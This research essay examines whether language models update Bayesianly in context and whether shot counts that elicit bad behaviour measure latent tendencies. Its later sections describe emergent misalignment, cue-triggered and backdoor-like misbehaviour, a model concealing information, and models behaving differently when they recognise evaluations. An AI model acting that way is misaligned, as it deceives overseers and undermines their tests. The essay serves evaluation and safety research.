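The order of independent tosses makes no difference to a Bayesian update. In the puzzle with seventeen coins, two heads and a tail, in any order, move the odds of coin A from 1/16 to 1/12. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If a predictor gives every order of an endless sequence of tosses the same probability, it must be equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over independent tosses, with some prior.

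Forecasts also don't drift on average when a predictor continues its own samples. Before any toss, the forecast for heads is 42.4%. If the predictor simulates a toss using that probability, its forecast for the next toss is 44.4% after a simulated head and 40.8% after a simulated tail. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is again 42.4%. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The forecast may change a lot within a single simulated sequence, but the average over many sequences stays the same because simulated tosses carry no information about the real coin.

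Finally, uncertainty shrinks at a known rate. If a coin's rate of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, the uncertainty about it falls in proportion to 1/√n. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and after 400 tosses about 2.5. Most priors make little difference by then. (With only two candidate coins, the uncertainty would fall much faster.)

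### Models that continue their own samples

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models 20, 50 or 100 coin tosses, stated in the prompt that the tosses were independent, and had each model continue the sequence 200 times. Each continuation was either half or twice as long as the original data. They compared the averages of the first and second halves of each continuation, and simulated a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

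With 50 observed tosses and short continuations, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With continuations of 100 tosses, more models fell outside the range. When the researchers extended the two open models' continuations to ten times the length of the data, the samples drifted steadily toward 1 (heads).

Results were worse on other data. On numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5's samples instead had too little variance, only 0.71. A Bayesian predictor's samples should have a variance above 1, because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also drifted on invented medical records that paired a fever with a diagnosis.

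The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how much the share of heads varied between its continuations. As the number of observed tosses grew, this uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. The two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst.

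Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, but they expect any approximate learner to fail sometimes on long continuations. If a model had a 1% chance of a lapse on each toss, 22% of 25-toss continuations would contain at least one lapse, compared with 63% of 100-toss continuations. Each lapse then becomes part of the data for later tosses. Lapses can't build up when an experimenter writes all the shots and measures only the next answer. The short continuations are therefore the more relevant test for shot counts. On that test, the coin results were fairly good and the bell-curve results were poor.

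The test also covers only predictors that treat the data as exchangeable. Falck and colleagues note that this doesn't strictly match the theory of Xie and colleagues, whose hidden Markov models produce tokens in a meaningful order. Sensitivity to order is a failure only when order carries no information. Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sequences that repeated heads, tails, tails, and measured the probability it assigned to each of the 64 possible sequences of the next six flips, only 3 of which fit the pattern. With little context the model produced random-looking flips, but by 39 flips it strongly favored the pattern. A predictor that ignored order could not have found the pattern, because it would have treated those flips the same as 13 heads and 26 tails in a shuffled order.

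### Biased starting points and short memories

A model might update correctly but start from a bad prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate errors in the prior from errors in updating. They described a coin toss in 50 ways, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and read the probability of heads directly from open models. Every model favored heads. When the researchers stated the coin's bias in the prompt, the base models mostly ignored it and kept the probability of heads at around 60% to 80%. Examples worked better, with three tosses bringing the forecasts much closer to the coin's true rate, though even 100 didn't close the gap completely.

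To examine how models update, Gupta and colleagues used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 tosses and 25% of the time for the next 50. They compared the models with a Bayesian forecaster that counts heads and tails but multiplies both counts by a retention factor before adding each new toss. Every toss counts equally if the factor is 1, but older tosses count less if it is smaller. The forecaster's effective memory is then 1/(1 − factor) tosses.

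| Model | Factor, base | Memory in tosses | Factor, tuned | Memory in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

The researchers conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of their errors come from poor priors. A memory of two tosses is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating about a fixed coin, but this coin changed, and a Bayesian who thought coins might change would also favor recent tosses. The fitted factors don't show how much these models forget when the coin stays the same. The error that remains after 100 tosses of an unchanging coin could come from forgetting or from a persistent preference for heads.

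With forgetting, the latest example counts most and its influence fades as more examples follow, whereas under the discount in *Belief Dynamics*, later examples add less than earlier ones.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

Language models fail an exact test of exchangeability, because reordering the examples usually changes their forecasts. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much this costs in prediction. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ its average forecast over all orders. They prove that

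average of KL(b‖q_g) over orders = KL(b‖q̄) + J

J is the extra loss from using a single order of the examples instead of averaging forecasts over orders, and it is zero only if order makes no difference. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 50%, and a model forecasts 40% for half of the orders and 60% for the rest. Its average forecast is also 50%, but with any single order its expected log loss is 0.020 nats higher than that of the Bayesian forecast.

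After 256 symbols from a two-symbol source, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. (The researchers had mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each model's forecast to keep probabilities away from zero.) These losses are small, but almost any sensible method agrees with Bayes' rule given that much data, so comparisons with little data are more informative. After one example from a four-symbol source, the order-averaged forecasts were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies. Observed frequencies are a weak alternative, though, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared. When the researchers instead added one to each count, as a Bayesian with a uniform prior would, the gap nearly disappeared.

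They traced the order effects to how transformers encode position. Small transformers trained without position information gave the same forecast for every order. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variance between orders by a factor of 21 and slightly increased the loss. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability of the correct answer varied between orders with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 16 orders raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which is within the margin of error.

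But a low average loss doesn't guarantee that small probabilities are accurate. If the correct probability of an answer is 1 in 1,000,000 and a model gives it 1 in 1,000, the average extra loss is about 0.0014 bits, far less than the amounts measured in Qwen. A model could pass this test and still have probabilities for rare behaviors that are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Small extra losses can also add up in the surprise budget. At 0.020 bits per example, 256 examples would add 3.5 nats to the total loss, making the calculated upper limit on the prior about 35 times too low.

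Chlon and colleagues also found that a linear formula could recover the number of heads and tosses almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To check whether Qwen used this information, they copied a small part of its activations from one prompt to another with different counts. This transferred 85% to 88% of the difference between the two forecasts, while copying random parts of the same size transferred essentially none.

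The model therefore uses the counts, which are all the data a Bayesian needs to forecast exchangeable coin tosses. But predicting from the observed frequency also requires the counts, so the experiment doesn't show that the network represents the probabilities of hypotheses. Gupta and colleagues found that how much attention Llama-3.1-8B gave a stretch of tosses had almost no correlation with how well it updated (0.02 and −0.03), so attention strength is a poor guide to how much an example has shifted the posterior.

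### When training on more tasks changes the prior

Researchers who train small networks control the training tasks, so they can calculate the ideal Bayesian answer. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that trained transformers matched the Bayesian predictor at all prompt lengths across a wide range of function families. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) takes this to mean that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors in the right training environment, but aren't inherently Bayesian.

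The match depends on the number of training tasks, as the earlier comparison of memorizing and generalizing predictors suggested. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, defined a task as a list of eight hidden weights. Each example paired eight input numbers with their weighted sum, plus some noise, and the network had to predict the sum from up to 16 examples. The researchers compared each network with both the memorizing predictor and the generalizing one, which for this problem is ridge regression.

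Networks trained on up to 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. The main network had a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data for each task made the network more like the memorizing predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold, while larger networks had a higher one.

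When trained on more than 64 tasks, the networks did better on new tasks but had a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor would have had. This contradicts the simple argument that training produces the Bayesian predictor for the training text. Raventós and colleagues call the behavior non-Bayesian with respect to the training distribution, though it is close to Bayesian for a broader prior.

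*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Its formula gives the log odds that a network will memorize instead of generalize:

log odds of memorizing = c × N^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorizing) − (penalty for extra complexity)

N is the number of training steps, and c and α are fitted constants. A third fitted constant sets the size of the penalty. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network uses the simpler, generalizing predictor. As N grows, the lower loss from memorizing may outweigh the penalty, and the network shifts toward memorizing. This would explain why some networks learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. With more training tasks, memorizing is more complex and the shift comes later.

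The researchers tested the formula on urns of colored balls, linear regression and a classification problem. The predicted weight on memorizing correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. The analysis covers only sequences like those in training, and it estimates complexity by compressing computer code, which may differ from how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. Even with many tasks, the urn networks kept moving slowly toward memorizing, which conflicts with what Raventós and colleagues found. Their threshold may therefore partly reflect how long people are willing to train.

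If this is right, two snapshots of the same network can have different priors even though both learned from the same text. A prior inferred from shot counts would then describe a model only at one point in its training. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that ordinary training sets the balance between prior and evidence but offers no direct control over it.

The claim that language models update by Bayes' rule is trivially true if any set of hypotheses is allowed. Any language model defines a probability for every possible text, so we could call it a Bayesian mixture with a single hypothesis, the model itself. The claim is informative only if researchers specify the hypotheses first, as Falck and colleagues did with independent tosses.

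### Rival mechanisms

One rival account is in-context gradient descent, in which the network's layers imitate the steps of a training algorithm fitting a small model to the examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that trained in-context learners closely match predictors trained by gradient descent. In linear regression, such a learner's best guess can match a Bayesian's.

A learner that fits a single line should still differ from a Bayesian one in the spread of its predictions, because it has no reason to widen its forecast when the line is uncertain. Chlon and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B predict the next number after four examples. In 95% of cases, its forecast was closer to the full Bayesian forecast than to that of a single fitted line. It was still far from both, at 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 1.43 bits from the fitted line's. The abrupt switches that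 Bigelow and colleagues reported are also difficult for regression accounts to explain, because those accounts predict steady improvement.

Another candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Induction heads could explain how a model continues a repeating pattern of coin tosses. Copying can also resemble Bayesian updating. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a model that copied a random earlier toss would give heads a 70% probability, compared with 67% for a Bayesian with a uniform prior. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the probabilities would be 70.0% and 69.6%.

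Persona questions better distinguish copying from Bayesian updating. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses balanced sets of these questions, so copying the most common answer would do no better than chance. More abstract copying might still work. But an induction head could help carry out a Bayesian update, so finding one wouldn't refute the claim that the model behaves as if it follows Bayes' rule.

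In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered performance. This is evidence against the idea that the model learns the task from scratch from the question-and-answer pairs, because random answers would give it nothing to learn. The result fits the Bayesian account, but it also fits any other account in which the model recognizes a task it already knows.

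*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) offers a Bayesian explanation for why large models follow flipped labels more readily than small ones. It represents a model's expectation about a label by a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of imaginary past examples. Suppose two models both initially give the flipped label a 1% probability. If one model's tally totals one example, a single real flipped example raises that probability to about 50%. If the other model's tally totals 100, reaching 50% takes 98 flipped examples. The paper suggests that larger models have smaller tallies and so adapt faster. In such a case, the crossover count measures how firmly a model holds its expectation, not which model initially thought the label less likely.

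### Which failures would spoil an inferred prior?

A preference for heads is part of the prior the experimenter wants to measure, not a failure of updating, though it is worth trying more than one wording, as Gupta and colleagues did. Departures from Bayes' rule vary widely in their effects. The table uses the worked example, with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 and 0.405 units of evidence per shot, to show where the crossover would come under several invented departures. It also shows the prior odds an experimenter would infer from each crossover by assuming exact updating.

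| Departure from exact updating | Crossover | Inferred odds against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Order adds or subtracts 1 unit at random | 32 or 37 | 370,000 or 2.7 million to 1 |
| Every shot adds an extra 0.05 units, whatever it contains | 30 | 220,000 to 1 |
| Old examples and the prior both fade, with a retention factor of 0.88 | 13 | 180 to 1 |
| Old examples fade but the prior doesn't | never | no estimate |

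Random order effects mostly add noise, which an experimenter can cancel out by shuffling the examples many times and averaging the log odds. Averaging the probabilities instead would make the prior look too high when a behavior is rare, because a few favorable orders would dominate the average.

A constant drift makes the curve steeper and the crossover earlier by the same factor, so multiplying the midpoint by the steepness still gives the right prior. The drift causes an error only if the experimenter takes the evidence per shot from a source other than this curve. A drift that starts only after many examples would bend the curve and bias the estimate.

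Forgetting distorts the estimate of the prior the most, even when the whole curve is measured. If the prior fades along with the old examples, the curve's midpoint and steepness imply prior odds of about 250 to 1, when the true odds are a million to 1. The first example would raise the log odds by 2.1 units and the thirteenth by only 0.4, so the curve could easily be mistaken for one in which later examples carry less evidence. If only the examples fade, their evidence never adds up to more than 3.4 units, so no number of examples could overcome prior odds worse than about 30 to 1.

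Falck, Gupta, Chlon and their colleagues didn't run these tests on personas, so we don't know how much models forget when the examples describe a speaker. An experimenter could find out by including one answer that doesn't fit the persona and comparing its influence at the start and end of the prompt. If the model were exactly Bayesian, the answer's position would make no difference. With a retention factor of 0.88, an answer at the start of a 13-shot prompt would have 22% of the influence of the same answer at the end.

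## What does a shot count say about a model's own tendencies?

Suppose an experimenter has shuffled the examples, measured the whole curve, checked for forgetting, and found a crossover count for each of several undesirable behaviors in one model. The experimenter might then take the behaviors with the lowest counts to be the model's strongest latent tendencies. This inference assumes that a behavior that needs few shots had high prior odds, and that high prior odds mean the model was already close to showing the behavior unprompted.

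Developers want to know whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and also whether it would do so when nobody asked. Shots that bring out a behavior show that the model can produce it. The proposal is to estimate from the number of shots whether the model would produce it unasked. If this worked, it would reduce the sampling needed for rare behaviors. A behavior that appears once in ten million replies takes tens of millions of samples to measure directly, while a few thousand prompts of different lengths may be enough to locate a crossover.

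### The case for reading counts as tendencies

Much of the theoretical support comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users see. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character would have written it. Someone who slips security holes into a user's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes secure code, so training on the insecure code makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

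In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning examples and shots are the same kind of evidence, and both change the log odds of a darker character against the usual Assistant. If a few shots were enough to bring out the darker character, the margin between the two would be small, and other evidence in the same direction, such as a hostile conversation or a batch of bad training data, could also overcome it. This is close to what people mean by a latent tendency. Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat too far, partly because post-trained models have a few internal features that their base models lack.

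Experiments on model internals also support a link. Marks and colleagues describe work by Runjin Chen and others, who found directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and in-context examples could all shift the model along these directions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. The paper traces this to a small set of directions that existed before the fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The original model was therefore already capable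 of this misbehavior, and a measure of how close it was to misbehaving that takes little compute would be valuable.

The persona questions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* also help the proposal. They are about what "you" would say, and the answers appear as the Assistant's own, so the shots are evidence about the Assistant rather than about someone else quoted in the text.

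### A speaker in the text, or the model itself?

The shots are still evidence only of how the Assistant behaves in that one conversation. After forty callous replies, any good text predictor should predict another, whatever the Assistant is like in a fresh conversation.

One example in *The Persona Selection Model* used less than one shot. Someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, the standard goal of a runaway AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this particular goal, and think the model drew on familiar portrayals of AI. The low shot count is better evidence that the theme is common in writing about AI than that making paperclips is one of the model's strongest tendencies.

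Examples in a prompt can also produce good behavior. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen helpful conversations in its prompt. This doesn't mean the base model had a tendency to be helpful, because with a different prompt it would have continued a quarrel or a legal contract just as readily.

A model with higher prior odds for a bad character also doesn't necessarily misbehave more often by default, because the usual Assistant may sometimes misbehave too. Suppose that in model A, the usual Assistant gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and a villain who always gives it has a prior of 1 in a billion. In model B, the usual Assistant gives it 0.01% of the time, but the villain has a prior of 1 in 1,000. Without any shots, model A gives the harmful answer about 18 times as often as model B. But the villain becomes more likely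 than the usual Assistant after one shot in model B and only after six in model A. Each harmful answer is weaker evidence for the villain in model A, because the usual Assistant gives that answer more often there.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether shots and training bring out the same character. It compared three ways of making four models malicious: fine-tuning on insecure code, a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and eight shots of evil answers. Another language model scored the replies to 2,000 user prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. The paper also measured how far each prompt was from the insecure code in the original model's activations.

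| Method | Mean harmfulness score | Correlation of harmfulness with distance from the insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.745 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.082 |
| Eight shots | 17.5 | +0.429 |

After fine-tuning, the models behaved worst on prompts that resembled the training data. With shots, the pattern was reversed on average, though it varied a lot between models. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model a general evil persona. The comparison with shots is less clear because the shots were answers to eight general questions instead of coding tasks, so a prompt unlike the code may have been similar to the shots. A fairer test would use the same examples for fine-tuning and for shots. Li and colleagues cite a report by Afonin and colleagues that narrow examples in a prompt can also cause broad misbehavior, which suggests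 that shots and fine-tuning have more in common than the table implies.

Fine-tuning may also change a model in a way that shots don't. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data can weaken a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as make a darker Assistant more likely. Weakening that ability changes how each character behaves, so a shift in prior odds can't fully describe the effect.

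Some tendencies may not belong to any one speaker. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that said a coin toss would decide between an ordinary probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Over many variants of the experiment, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences seemed to affect the result even though the model was writing the user's message. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or that the network has acquired preferences of its own. Either way, shots in the Assistant's replies test only one of the places where a tendency might appear.

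### Why a high count may be no comfort

A behavior can need many shots simply because its examples are uninformative. An insult is obvious from a single line, but subtle sabotage looks like ordinary work apart from one small flaw, so a shot of it might provide only 0.05 units of evidence. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and no discount, the crossover would come after about 138 shots, compared with 17 in the worked example. Behaviors that people also find hard to notice could therefore have some of the highest shot counts.

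A model may also lack the skill to copy what the examples show. *Belief Dynamics* mostly avoids this problem by using behaviors the researchers thought a capable model could follow accurately. A ranking that mixed persona questions with difficult tasks could be affected by it.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on artificial languages, whose strings follow a fixed grammar but have no meaning. How well a model learned from examples in its prompt depended on which tokens served as the language's symbols. Changing the symbols does not change the grammar, so a stronger inclination toward the grammar can hardly explain the difference. Larger models also did better with examples in the prompt, although size made no such difference to fine-tuning.

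In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance first improved with more examples and later declined, falling sharply above 900. If a behavior hasn't appeared by then, the model may be handling the very long prompt badly, rather than starting with a low prior for the behavior.

### Behavior that depends on a cue

A model can be likely to misbehave in one setting but show no sign of it in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When a prompt asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were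 misaligned.

The researchers got higher rates of misaligned answers by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code in its training. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. These models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained a cue related to code.

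These experiments varied the wording of the prompt, not the number of shots, but the Bayesian account predicts what adding shots would do. Shots that show bad answers to prompts without the cue are evidence against the hypothesis that the Assistant misbehaves only when the cue is present, because that hypothesis predicts good answers there. Enough of these shots may still make the model misbehave, by raising the probability of an Assistant that is bad everywhere. The crossover would then reflect the prior on that Assistant and would not measure the model's tendency to misbehave only when the cue is present.

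When the cue is present, the model misbehaves without any shots. If the cue is a secret phrase, the model could be almost certain to misbehave when the prompt contains it and have the same curve as a harmless model on every other prompt. An experimenter might also include a cue by accident, for instance by writing the shots as code, and the shot count would then be low because of the format. To detect this, the experimenter can fill the prompt with good answers in the same format and see whether the model still misbehaves.

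*The Persona Selection Model* describes a thought experiment in which a model conceals information without playing a bad character. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to do this by playing Alice most of the time and switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The model would then withhold the information every time, although Bob answers honestly and Alice never answers the question. An experimenter who gave the model shots of a lying speaker would be measuring its prior on a liar, which could be tiny despite this consistent concealment.

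### Responding to the test

A prompt with a hundred questions about ruthlessness, each followed by an answer, resembles little other than a test. The persona questions have been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen them in training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, reports signs that recent models recognize evaluations. The speaker thought this came mostly from alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from capability training in an earlier model, but was not certain. If recognition can arise at different stages of training, two versions of a model may respond differently to the same shots because only one recognizes the test.

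Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior even if no training example shows the model how to act in one. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. The documents said that it adds type hints, a kind of optional label, to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

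Each shot in a persona experiment may therefore be evidence both that the speaker is ruthless and that someone is running a test. The count will be too low if the model has learned to continue whatever pattern a test presents, and too high if it has learned to behave especially well when tested. An experimenter can't tell from the count alone whether it is too low or too high.

Hiding the examples in realistic material, such as a long customer-service record, may help. But a capable model might notice signs of a test that its designers missed, and the new format could also change how much evidence each shot provides. Good results on the test give no reason to think the model isn't adjusting its behavior to the test, so the experimenter needs independent evidence, perhaps from studying the model's activations.

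### Shots compared with fine-tuning examples

Another way to estimate how close a model is to a behavior is to count the fine-tuning examples needed to produce it. Unlike shots, whose effect ends with the prompt, fine-tuning carries over to new conversations and can teach the model skills it never had.

Despite this difference, the number of in-context examples and the number of fine-tuning examples needed both depend on the model's prior and on how easily it learns. If fine-tuning examples worked exactly like Bayesian evidence, the crossover formula would apply to them too, but the evidence per example would depend partly on the developer's settings. Larger weight updates or more passes through the data can lower the number of examples needed, even when the original model is the same.

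Fine-tuning is more useful for checking whether a high shot count comes from missing skill. If 100 shots fail to produce a behavior but training on a few examples produces it on new questions, the model probably had most of the skill already. Training a model directly on examples of the task should also make it harder for the model to hide an ability than prompting alone does. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the result shows what training can bring out, which may not be what the original model would do by default.

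Studies that use both methods find no fixed exchange rate between shots and training examples:

- In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three shots matched the performance of tuning on 5,000 examples.
- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a task where 100 shots gave Gemini 1.5 Pro an accuracy of about 20%, while fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples.
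- In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose from 42.4% with one shot to 89.3% with 16, then barely changed with 32. Two fine-tuning methods were still improving at 32 examples.

Ghosh and colleagues made the most careful comparison, giving each model the same strings, from 1 to 1,024 of them, as shots and as training data. The two methods had similar effects on the probabilities of new strings while a model had only partly learned a language, but the effects diverged as the model improved. This is mildly encouraging for crossover counts, which also measure a model partway through a change.

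Ghosh and colleagues warn against comparing raw probabilities between the two methods, since one changes the prompt and the other changes the weights. They instead checked whether a model gave correct strings higher probability than incorrect ones. For persona questions, the equivalent would be to compare the probability of the persona's answer with that of the opposite answer to the same question.

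All four studies measured skills rather than traits. A direct test of the proposal would measure how many shots and how many training examples one model needs to learn each of a dozen traits, using the same questions for both counts. If a shared prior largely determines both counts, ranking the traits by either one should give a similar order. Similar rankings wouldn't prove that a shared prior is responsible, because some traits may be easier to learn by either method, but clearly different rankings would be strong evidence against treating either count as a measure of the model's tendencies.

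More bad training data doesn't always bring out more bad behavior, either. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o what it would wish for, using the system prompt that resembled code. Its misaligned answers to this question could become less common as the share of insecure code in the training data rose, even though misaligned answers became more common on average across all the questions. The number of training examples needed to bring out bad behavior may therefore depend heavily on the question asked.

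### Where counts are still useful

A low shot count shows that a model can produce a behavior and that a modest amount of text can bring it out. A high count is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the count could also be high if the examples were uninformative, the model lacked the needed skill, the prompt lacked a cue that triggers the behavior, or the model recognized that it was being tested. Using shot counts to rank different behaviors, or models from different developers, requires assumptions that nobody has tested.

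Comparing versions of one model is easier to justify. A developer could run the same examples, in the same format and the same set of orders, on every new version. If the crossover for an undesirable persona dropped from 60 shots to 20, the developer would have reason to investigate, even before knowing whether the prior or the evidence per shot had changed. The examples should stay out of the training data so that later versions don't learn to recognize them. An unchanged count is less informative, because training could have introduced a behavior tied to a cue that the examples don't contain.

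Shot counts are also useful for forecasting what a model will do in long contexts. The aim is to predict how many examples it takes to change the behavior, so the experimenter doesn't need to infer a prior or a tendency. *Belief Dynamics* suggests that predicting these transition points could become important for safety.

However, a forecast has to account for real conversations mixing good and bad replies, whereas test prompts usually show the behavior in every example. In the worked example, each demonstrated answer adds 0.405 to the log odds of the hypothesis and each opposite answer subtracts 1.39, so the log odds rise only if more than about 77% of the answers fit the hypothesis. If 70% did, the model would move further from the behavior as the conversation got longer, even though 17 matching examples in a row would have been enough to reach the crossover.
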